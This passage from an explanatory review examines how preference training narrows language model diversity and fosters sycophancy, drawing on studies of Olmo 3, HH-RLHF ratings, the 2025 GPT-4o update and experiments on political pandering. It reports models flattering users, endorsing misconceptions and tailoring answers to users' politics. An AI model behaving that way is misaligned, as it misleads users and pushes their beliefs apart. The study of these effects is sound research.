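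That last calculation is valid only for very short answers. The researchers measured typicality per token (a token is a word or part of a word), but the exponent applies to the probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the same bias gives an α of 0.57/200, or about 0.003, and an exponent of about 1.03 with β at 0.1 and 1.3 with β at 0.01. The estimates are good evidence that these raters leaned towards predictable text, but they don't show that this preference accounts for much of the narrowing in stories or essays.

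A base model's probabilities are also an imperfect measure of familiarity, and the paper calls them a "tractable proxy". Clear, relevant text is usually more probable than muddled text, and two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and relevance. Part of α may therefore reflect good writing, which raters were right to prefer.

### How close training comes to the optimum

The formulas describe the end point of training, but developers can stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 talk by John Schulman as a sign that OpenAI does this. They accept that stopping early reduces the bias but argue that it can't remove it, because training still moves the model towards a biased target.

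It is hard to say how much protection this gives. Going from an even split between two answers to always giving the same one is a divergence of only 0.69, so a model could lose all its variety on some questions while staying fairly close to its reference model overall. But finished models do keep some variety, as Karouzos and colleagues found with Olmo 3's stories. Odds of a million to one are best read as a limit that training approaches, and only measurements before and after each stage can show how close it gets.

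After Slocum and colleagues trained a small model with DPO, its confidence in its multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy less well than before, a change in the predicted direction. The training data came from AI judgments, so this is evidence about preference training in general and not about human ratings.

Luck may also matter along the way. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers that it samples itself, so answers it already gives often have more influence on the next update. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that without a KL penalty, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers i and j changes over training time t according to

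d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p is the probability of an answer and a is the amount by which its score exceeds the model's current average. Suppose a model gives two equally good answers 30% and 20% of the time, and a worthless one the other 50%. The good answers score 1 and the worthless one 0, so a is 0.5 for both good answers. The right side is 0.15 − 0.10, which is positive, and the leading answer pulls further ahead although it is no better.

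This is cumulative advantage within a single training run. The model's current tendencies play the same role as download counts did in the music worlds, but no rater needs to see what others chose. Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a simple grid with four equally good regions. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, put most of the probability on one of them.

However, that test used scores from a formula, and the equation leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls equally good answers back towards their original ratio. Standard DPO shouldn't have this feedback loop because it learns from a fixed set of pairs instead of the model's own samples.

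### When disagreement is noise

Favouring the majority is useful if the minority's ratings are mostly mistakes. Slocum and colleagues report that raters in HH-RLHF disagree 37% of the time, and note that other researchers think much of this is random error. A typical split of 75/25 would produce about that rate. If the 25% are mistakes, making the majority's choice nearly certain removes them, as a majority vote would.

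If the 25% come from raters who want something else, training removes their preferences rather than mistakes. The pooled ratings look the same either way, so the case for sharpening depends on the question. An arithmetic problem has a right answer that careless raters may miss, but people can disagree about income inequality without anyone having made a mistake.

Sharpening can reduce performance even on problems with right answers. On easy and medium mathematics problems, Slocum and colleagues' ordinary DPO model did better than versions they had trained to stay more varied. On the hardest problems, where each model had up to 128 attempts, a more varied version did better. Using the most likely approach is a good strategy for a single attempt, but repeating it wastes the other attempts if it is wrong.

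The size of the distortion is also uncertain. Xiao and colleagues point out that real reward models often fit the raters' preferences poorly. Dividing the models' scores by β may bring them closer to the true preferences, so a β below 1 doesn't always exaggerate the majority.

### Several good answers, or no real preference

People may also disagree about which answer is best while finding several acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. The paper uses the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. Some people would say 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

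The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they judged. If they had scattered the same number of acceptances at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure therefore mainly reflects how readily people accept answers rather than whether they agree on which ones are valid.

Chua and colleagues didn't train a model, so their study can't show what training would do to the acceptable answers that came second. The formula suggests this depends on how raters choose when they have to pick one. If they split evenly, both answers keep their original shares. If 60% lean towards one, perhaps because it sounds more familiar, and the reference model gives both equally often, then with β at 0.1 the trained model gives the favoured answer 98% of the time. This can happen even if nearly everyone would have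 been happy with the other answer, because a comparison records only which one a rater prefers, not whether both are acceptable.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether raters' choices express stable preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may give a different answer months later. Other people form a preference on the spot, so the wording of a question or the order of the options can sway them. Ghafouri and colleagues think many ratings probably do reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better, but they doubt this for contested matters such as political neutrality.

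One study looked for inconsistent raters in two datasets of human feedback and found that their inconsistency skewed the ratings in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of what was harmful on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

If a minority's ratings don't reflect any stable view, training against them doesn't suppress anyone's opinion, but it can still turn an accident of wording into an answer that the model gives almost every time. Careless raters also do little to protect variety. If half the raters choose at random and the other half split 80/20, the pooled split is 65/35. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the optimal model still gives the majority's answer 99.8% of the time.

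## The view that other parts of training do most of the narrowing

The formulas for majority amplification describe only how preference training changes the variety a model has when that stage begins. A rival view is that most of the variety is already gone by then, because the model spent the previous stage imitating a huge number of similar answers.

People first linked ratings to mode collapse partly because of a misunderstanding about text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model that gave more uniform answers than its base model. A post called "Mysteries of mode collapse" speculated that this was connected to RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* recounts that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to imitate samples chosen for their high ratings, rather than training it with RLHF.

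### Variety at each stage of Olmo 3

The best evidence for the rival view comes from Karouzos and colleagues. They could track variety through each stage of training because Olmo 3's developers publish a copy of the model from each one. They tested thirteen versions, each with seven billion parameters, on fifteen tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions. All thirteen belong to the same family, which splits into three lines after the base model.

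The Think line is trained to reason at length before it answers. It was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked answers from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through DPO on about 200,000 pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The Instruct line, which answers directly, started from the fine-tuned Think model. It was fine-tuned on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, before its own DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line skipped fine-tuning and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

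The table shows how much the average embedding distance between sixteen answers to the same prompt changed at each stage. Each change is a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the fifteen tasks.

| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | skipped |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | skipped |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% | 93% |

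In the Think line, nearly all the loss came from fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the two teachers, whose answers cover only a small part of what the base model might have written. The Instruct results support this explanation. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had only 38% of the base model's variety, and a second round of fine-tuning raised this to 62%, leaving a net loss of 38%. Imitation can therefore widen a model's range as well as narrow it, depending on the examples. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge, however, that some of the recovery may come from retraining a narrowed model on anything new.

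DPO had little variety left to remove in the Think line, and it slightly increased variety on three mathematics and programming tasks. It removed much more in the Instruct line. Fine-tuning came first and so had more variety to remove, which makes it fairer to compare the share of the remaining variety that each stage removed. Fine-tuning removed 38% of the base model's variety, leaving the Instruct model with 62%. DPO then removed 23 percentage points, or 37% of what was left, which is almost the same share.

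The averages also combine tasks with very different results. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, fine-tuning removed 20% of the base model's variety in the Instruct line, and DPO removed 53%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the losses were 7% and 48%. On these tasks, preference training still greatly reduced variety, even though it came after fine-tuning.

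The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their variety, but this is limited evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't cause narrowing, because the models also improved very little. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they got between 50% and 61% right on the first attempt, compared with about 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Training that changes a model's accuracy so little might also be expected to preserve most of its variety. The kind of reward also made a difference. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of its variety on average, and the one rewarded for working code kept 88%.

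Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' answers were alike because the models reasoned before answering, by suppressing the reasoning and sampling again. On most tasks, variety hardly changed, which suggests that the narrowing is in the trained model itself. Summaries were an exception. For the Reddit posts, average distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got much worse, so some of the extra variety probably came from bad summaries.

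All of this evidence comes from one family of fairly small models, and each training stage changed both the method and the data. Nobody applied DPO to the base model without fine-tuning it first, or ran DPO on the same pairs after two different kinds of fine-tuning. Most of the preference pairs also came from models, and a GPT model judged some of them. The study therefore tests preference training as Olmo 3's developers practise it, with little use of human ratings.

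### Losing mistakes and losing alternatives

A base model makes many mistakes, and each kind of mistake adds to its measured variety. Suppose it answers a mathematics problem sixteen times and gets eight right, using two methods, while the other eight answers are wrong in eight different ways. A trained model that gets all sixteen right has less measured variety, even if it still uses both methods. Dropping one of the methods would also remove some useful variety.

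Karouzos and colleagues separated the two kinds of loss by also measuring variety among correct answers alone. If variety falls by 0.10 among all answers and by 0.06 among correct ones, they count 60% of the loss as real narrowing and the rest as quality control. They could do this for the six tasks with checkable answers. Real narrowing made up 57% to 64% of the loss in mathematics and 38% on MBPP, a set of simple programming problems. On the other tasks it ranged from under 10% to 83%, so the harmless share of the loss varies widely by task.

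Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that researchers should count only distinct answers that are good enough to use, because variety among unusable answers is worth nothing. They gave models from the Llama and Tülu families 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified a program's inputs but not its purpose. For each task they sampled 32 programs, ran them on test inputs, and treated two programs as different only if their outputs differed. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and always returned something.

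Models with preference training produced more distinct valid programs than base models or models with fine-tuning alone. However, a larger share of their valid programs were duplicates than with fine-tuning alone. For example, if one model writes 10 valid programs, 9 of them distinct, and another writes 25, 15 of them distinct, the second gives a user more to choose from even though a larger share of its programs are duplicates.

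Their result for stories needs more caution. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, and the researchers multiplied the pair's two quality scores by the difference between the stories. Suppose a base model's stories each score 0.3 for quality and differ by 0.8, while a trained model's each score 0.8 and differ by only 0.4. The products are 0.07 and 0.26, so the trained model scores much higher with half the variety. Before the adjustment for quality, the preference-trained models' stories were much more alike than those of the base or fine-tuned models. The interpretation of the result therefore depends on how far one trusts the quality scores, since a judge that gives conventional stories higher scores would favour models that write them.

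Someone who wants one good program only benefits when a model stops giving bad answers. Bad answers are harder to identify on the questions that matter most for users' opinions, because those questions have no agreed correct answers.

### Contested questions and longer answers

The Think line's losses of variety on TruthfulQA (79%) and PRISM (78%) were among its largest. Karouzos and colleagues used the PRISM dataset to test answers on contested topics, and they group it with TruthfulQA as a test of whether a model can represent different perspectives. But TruthfulQA's questions have right answers, so a loss of variety there might be an improvement, though it wasn't always. The most common of sixteen answers scored lower than a single answer, because the models had settled on some of the misconceptions that the questions were designed to expose.

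On PRISM, fine-tuning caused most of the loss of variety in both lines. The Instruct line lost 65% of the base model's variety to fine-tuning and another 11% to DPO. The Think model's answers were close together in embedding space, but a measure of contradiction showed that they still contradicted one another on balance, while the Instruct model's did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think model's contradictions reflected a range of opinions or mere inconsistency.

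Another possibility is that a single answer now contains the variety that used to be spread over several. If asked five times whether a disputed claim is true, a base model might answer yes three times and no twice, while a chat model might give both sides every time. The chat model's answers would be nearly identical, but a reader would learn more about the disagreement from one of them than from one of the base model's.

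Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found this pattern in Llama 2. They put 434 contested yes-or-no questions to the base and chat versions, took five answers to each, and had GPT-4 label them as yes, no, both or other. The base model mostly picked a side, while the chat model mostly gave both and was much more consistent across its answers. The chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long. On a further 50 open-ended questions, the information they found in the base model's answers but not in the chat model's tended to be unhelpful.

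This weakens any argument that infers suppressed opinions from similar answers alone. It is less clear that it rules out ratings as a cause. An answer that presents both sides is much like the compromise option that wins under Borda count because nobody ranks it last, so pooled ratings could be one reason chat models write this way. An answer can also present two sides and omit others. If every user reads the same two arguments in the same order, they may all miss a third position.

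Current models seem to leave out many viewpoints. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,208 people, chosen to represent the US population, about eight models' answers to 60 questions, and scored the models on how well their answers represented the range of viewpoints. The average scores were between 0.35 and 0.41 out of a possible 1. There is no score for base models, so these results don't show whether training raised or lowered the coverage. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, which introduces the evaluation method *PluralEval*, also finds that answers cover fewer views once a model has information about the user's beliefs.

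### The chat template

Some of the narrowing depends on how people prompt a finished model. Chat software wraps each message in a template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. These markers appear throughout fine-tuning, so models may learn to associate them with a particular way of answering.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five models the same instructions with and without the template. The models gave more varied answers without it in 41 of 45 comparisons. In one demonstration, they asked for a random news item 1,024 times. With the plain instruction, the headlines covered sport, health, politics and other subjects, but with the template they were overwhelmingly about science. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones while keeping its layout restored only a little variety, as did using plain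 labels for the two speakers.

The model is the same in both conditions, so it could still produce the full range of headlines after training. This doesn't settle which stage of training made the template narrow the model's answers, since preference training normally uses the template too. Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Tülu 3 from just before preference training, gave the most varied answers of the five models on all nine tasks when all of them used the template. This is at best a hint that preference training is the cause, because the models came from different developers and learned from different data.

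### Earlier comparisons, including one with human ratings

Human raters played a much larger part in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained Meta's first LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitating existing summaries and then by reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on about 64,000 comparisons made by people. Across sixteen summaries of each of 500 posts, those from the RLHF model were much less varied in wording and meaning than those from the model trained only by imitation, although they contradicted one another about as often.

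This is direct evidence that preference training on human ratings can narrow a model after fine-tuning. Similar narrowing happens without human raters. On the same collection of Reddit posts, Olmo 3's Instruct line lost about a quarter of its remaining variety during DPO, which used preference pairs that came largely from models.

Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model without training against it, by drawing sixteen summaries of each post from the fine-tuned model and keeping the highest-scoring one. Across different posts, the summaries chosen this way were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the fine-tuned model's ordinary output, while the RLHF model's were somewhat more alike. Training the model to raise its scores therefore made summaries of different posts more similar, whereas selecting summaries by score did not.

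According to the mathematical account, a stronger KL penalty should preserve more of the fine-tuned model's variety, but when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, variety fell. They don't explain this, but it suggests that the formula for the best possible model may not predict the outcome of a real training run. They also found no meaningful difference in variety on general instructions, though they suspect that their measures, which suit short texts, worked poorly on long answers.

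Other early studies differed on which stage of training causes the narrowing. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, distinguished variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished texts, and found that fine-tuning and reward-based training affected them differently. On reasoning problems, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) traced the loss to fine-tuning. As models became more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, they became less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning didn't repair this. Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest why such studies conflict. If the loss depends on how varied the examples are and how much variety reaches the next stage, the stage responsible will differ between training recipes.

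### How much human rating is left

When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, people supplied new ratings every week. Olmo 3, from 2025, was trained largely without them. Other models wrote its example answers and supplied most of its preference pairs, and a program checked the results in the last stage of training for the Think and Instruct lines. Developers can also write principles and have a model judge answers by them, so people shape the judgments without rating individual answers.

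Olmo 3 is only one recipe, and a commercial developer with millions of users can collect human judgments more easily. It is uncertain how much of the training signal in commercial chat models still comes from human ratings. In open models the share is probably small, since models also made the judgments in most of the popular public datasets for DPO. To the extent that commercial developers use model judgments instead of human ratings, new human ratings can't be the main direct cause of narrowing in recent models.

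Human ratings could still cause some of the narrowing indirectly. The models that write training examples or judge answers have often been trained on human ratings themselves. Olmo 3's Instruct line learned from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers, and OpenAI had used RLHF to build ChatGPT. If raters taught those models a narrow style, Olmo 3 would have picked it up during fine-tuning, and anyone comparing Olmo 3's training stages would attribute the loss of diversity to imitation. Nobody has measured how much of that loss began with human ratings of the earlier models.

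### What defenders of the majority view can answer

Besides pointing to inherited ratings, defenders of the majority view can argue that variety is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and most raters prefer B. If preference training reverses the two percentages, a measure of variety shows no change, but the model now gives the majority's answer 90% of the time and people who want A rarely get it. So the stage of training that removes the most variety might not be the one that determines whose preferred answer the model usually gives.

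Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied which answers a model still gives after post-training. Their questions were about everyday decisions, and each offered two actions that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, using fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF with labels that all favoured that side.

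All three methods made the chosen side dominant, including on topics that the training had left out. With fine-tuning, the models chose it on nearly every new question after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. They also became worse at taking the opposite side when told to. Dierking and colleagues found that this was mostly because the models could no longer recognise which answer expressed the opposing value, and much less because they refused to give an answer they had recognised. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability.

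These results suggest that a one-sided training signal matters more than the stage of training at which it is used. They partly support both views, since imitation and preference training were each enough to produce the effect. They don't show that a 60/40 split among real raters would have the same effect, because the researchers constructed the labels and, in the main experiments, made them unanimous.

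### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could separate the explanations by training three copies of one fine-tuned model on the same prompts, with the same two answers to each prompt. Only the preference labels would differ. Several people would judge each pair of answers for the first copy, a model would judge each pair for the second, and the labels for the third would be shuffled so that they carried no consistent preference.

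Shuffled labels are the important control. If raters are equally likely to choose either answer, the formula for the best model leaves the odds between the two unchanged, so any narrowing would have to come from the training procedure. But with only one random label per pair, a model might memorise the labels, which is a reason to collect several judgments of each pair and shuffle them all. Consistent labels will probably also move a model further from its starting point than shuffled ones, so it would make sense to compare the three models at the same distance from that point.

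If all three models narrowed equally, the narrowing would not depend on the ratings. If the human and model labels had the same effect and the shuffled ones had none, the cause would be consistent preferences, whether they came from people or a model. If human labels caused more narrowing than model labels, that would point to something particular to people, such as typicality bias. The individual judgments would also allow a more precise test of the majority view. That view predicts how far the probability of the minority's preferred answer should fall on each prompt, given how the raters split and the size of the KL penalty.

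Repeating the experiment on the base model, without fine-tuning it first, would show how much variety preference training removes on its own. It would also avoid examples written by models that had already learned from ratings. A limited version could start with the 64,000 Reddit comparisons, which already have human labels, so researchers would only need to add a model's judgments and a shuffled set.

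## The view that ratings teach models to agree with each user, which drives beliefs apart

Researchers measure mode collapse by sampling many answers to one prompt. This doesn't show how answers differ when people with opposing views ask about the same thing in their own words. A model might give two such people opposite answers, even if each of them gets the same answer every time. According to the sycophancy view, ratings teach models to give these opposite answers because people prefer answers that agree with them.

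### How one score can produce opposite answers

A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so the same answer can score well after one prompt and badly after another. If prompts reveal what users think, the reward model can learn to score answers higher when they agree with the user. It can learn this from pooled ratings even if the raters disagree about everything else.

Suppose Ana supports rent control and Ben opposes it. 70% of a developer's raters share Ana's view and 30% share Ben's. Each rater rates answers to questions they wrote, and prefers the answer that supports their own view 80% of the time. The reference model argues for and against rent control equally often, and β is 0.1.

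If people mention their views in their prompts, the reward model gets two kinds of prompt. When the prompt included "I support rent control", 80% of raters preferred the case for it, and when it included "I oppose rent control", 80% preferred the case against. The formula for the best model turns both majorities into odds of about a million to one for the answer raters preferred. Ben's side is outnumbered, but that doesn't reduce its odds, because its ratings are attached to different prompts.

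If everyone types "Would rent control work here?", the reward model has no information about which group a user belongs to. The case in favour wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of comparisons, and the best model makes that case to both groups 99% of the time.

| | Ana gets the case in favour | Ben gets the case in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Views visible in the prompt | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| Views hidden | 99% | 99% |

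The same raters can therefore produce a model that divides its users or one that tells them all the same thing. Suppose Ana is at 6 and Ben is at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, with the case in favour at 8 and the case against at 2, and each moves a quarter of the way towards what they read. If the model can see their views, Ana reads the case in favour and Ben reads the case against, so they end up at 6.5 and 3.5, and the gap between them grows from 2 to 3. If their views are hidden, both read the case in favour, so they end up at 6.5 and 5, and the gap shrinks to 1.5.

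The example depends on raters rewarding agreement with the user. If raters instead judged other people's questions by their own politics, the model would learn to give the answer Ana's side prefers to both kinds of prompt, as the majority view predicts. Raters on both sides might also prefer a balanced answer, in which case Ana and Ben would both get one. Pooled ratings are enough to produce the split, though developers could also build it in deliberately with personalised reward models, which score answers differently for different people.

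Penn State describes research in which models mirrored users' political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation, so users don't have to state their politics for a model to mirror them.

### How much raters reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provide the classic evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF for 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They estimated how much each feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer. No single feature changed it by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive, and raters also favored truthful answers.

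Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, repeated the exercise on three sets of human ratings. A language model placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. The first set, HH-RLHF, comes from crowdworkers who chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves. The second comes from Chatbot Arena, where voters judged answers to their own requests. The third, Community Alignment, is a newer dataset designed to capture diverse values, with raters from five countries.

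| Preferred answer was | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the two older datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. These preferences are weak, but training could amplify them. If two answers differed only in agreeableness, then under the assumptions of the rent control example, the best model would give the agreeable one 97% of the time with the older datasets' preference and 73% with Community Alignment's. Real answers differ in many other ways, so this shows only that a small preference isn't necessarily harmless.

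Bhattacharjee and colleagues draw the more reassuring conclusion that the data don't support a general taste for flattery, since raters often favoured agreement where it was appropriate, such as when the user made a correct factual claim. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the results varied by dataset. The more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena (by 23 percentage points) and HH-RLHF (by 3 points), but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment.

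That distinction matters less if the worry is that opinions will move apart, because appropriate agreement can also cause this. A model could correctly tell Ana that rent control protects sitting tenants and Ben that it can discourage building, and both might become more confident. On contested moral and interpersonal claims, the agreeable answer led by 15 points in HH-RLHF, 20 in Chatbot Arena and 3 in Community Alignment.

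### From ratings to behaviour

Even if raters reward agreement, training may not make a model more sycophantic, because they also reward accuracy. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses were less likely to endorse a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it.

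Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues point out that training with a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, but Claude 2 remained sycophantic.

They also wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Those raters weren't the users who held the misconceptions, and they weren't allowed to check facts, so some of them probably chose the endorsement because they believed it, rather than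 because they liked being agreed with.

AI judges can have a similar effect without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against an AI judge whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to increase such agreement, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

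### The GPT-4o update

The best-known real case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

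OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

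Thumbs-up data closely fits the mechanism in the rent control example, because the person rating the response is the same user the model may be agreeing with, and the prompt often reveals that user's opinion. But OpenAI called its account an early assessment and didn't publish a test of the thumbs signal separate from the other changes. The account is also evidence that other rewards can restrain sycophancy, since the main reward signal had apparently done so before the changes.

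User approval influenced the launch as well as the training. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and the company's launch checks did not test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model largely because of the users' response. Even a developer that never trained on thumbs-up data could end up with a sycophantic model by trying several versions and keeping the one users liked best.

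### How far chatbots adapt to a user's politics

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. A DeepSeek model simulated each user by playing one of five political characters, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, in one of three tones. The characters never stated their ideology outright. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations, and recommended different news sources to different characters.

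The simulated users tried to persuade the chatbot and ended the conversation with a code word once they believed they had succeeded. A polite concession might therefore count as agreement. The agreement rate ranged from 50% to 98% across characters and tones, and was usually lowest for the confrontational tone.

ChatGPT's answers to the factual questions at the end of each session are harder to explain away. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, it flatly said no about 60 to 70% of the time to the most conservative character, compared with over 85% for centrists and liberals. It hedged more with the conservative, for example by mentioning "concerns" first. But it almost always denied to every character that vaccines do more harm than good, so pandering seems to have been strongest where the question left room to hedge.

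Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper limit, since real users argue less clearly and consistently than the simulated ones. They also analysed 7,674 political conversations between real people and older GPT models, scoring each side's vocabulary from −1 (liberal terms such as "undocumented worker") to 1 (conservative terms such as "illegal immigrant"). A one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in the chatbot's. This suggests that the chatbots adapted to their users, although a chatbot can borrow a user's words without endorsing the user's opinion.

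Memory and user profiles could strengthen the pattern by revealing more about the user. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Including a previous conversation also raised it, even when that conversation was with somebody else, so part of the effect comes from having any personal context rather than from knowing this user's views.

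These experiments measure what finished chatbots do. They don't trace the behaviour to ratings, and they don't show that anybody's opinion changed.

### Whether agreement makes people more extreme

An experiment on how chatbots affect people's opinions needs a control group that doesn't discuss the topic with one. If researchers compare only an agreeing chatbot with a disagreeing one, the disagreeing one might cause the whole difference.

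*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. On seven-point scales, people who got the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. That version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, which makes the result more relevant to ordinary use. But the experiments had no neutral group or group without advice, so they can't show how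 much the endorsement itself changed people's minds.

Participants also rated the endorsing answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, although those answers made them less willing to apologise. A developer that trained on such ratings would reward endorsement. If both people in a quarrel consulted the same chatbot, each might become more certain that the other should apologise first.

The experiment in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also lacks a group without a chatbot. Its 83 participants prepared for an online discussion with a chatbot that reinforced their views, opposed them or stayed balanced. Those with the opposing chatbot changed their opinions most. Those with the reinforcing chatbot afterwards used more agreeable language with their human partner, which would be surprising if hearing their own views repeated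 had made them more hostile to other people's.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of political opinions. It reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, on gun control, people talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to validate their views, a version instructed to challenge them, or the standard model. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026).

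*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4 points, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. If supporters and opponents of gun control both moved outwards by 2.7 points, the gap between them would grow by about 5.4. The sycophancy view predicts this pattern, but the chatbot needed special instructions to produce it. The standard model didn't make people significantly more extreme, though the researchers had expected it to.

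The third experiment suggests that the validating chatbot changed opinions through the one-sided facts it cited, and that its validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. When both chatbots cited facts, people who had talked to the validating one ended up with more extreme views than those who had talked to the challenging one. When neither cited facts, there was no such difference.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a sampling problem. Suppose there are as many facts for rent control as against it, and each one doubles or halves the odds that the policy works. Ana starts out 60% confident that it works and hears five facts in favour from a sycophantic chatbot, which multiply her odds of 1.5 by 32 and leave her 98% confident. Ben starts at 40%, hears five facts against, and drops to 2%. Every fact is true, and their only mistake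 is to treat facts chosen to suit them as a fair sample. Real people may well make this mistake, because Rathje and colleagues' participants regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

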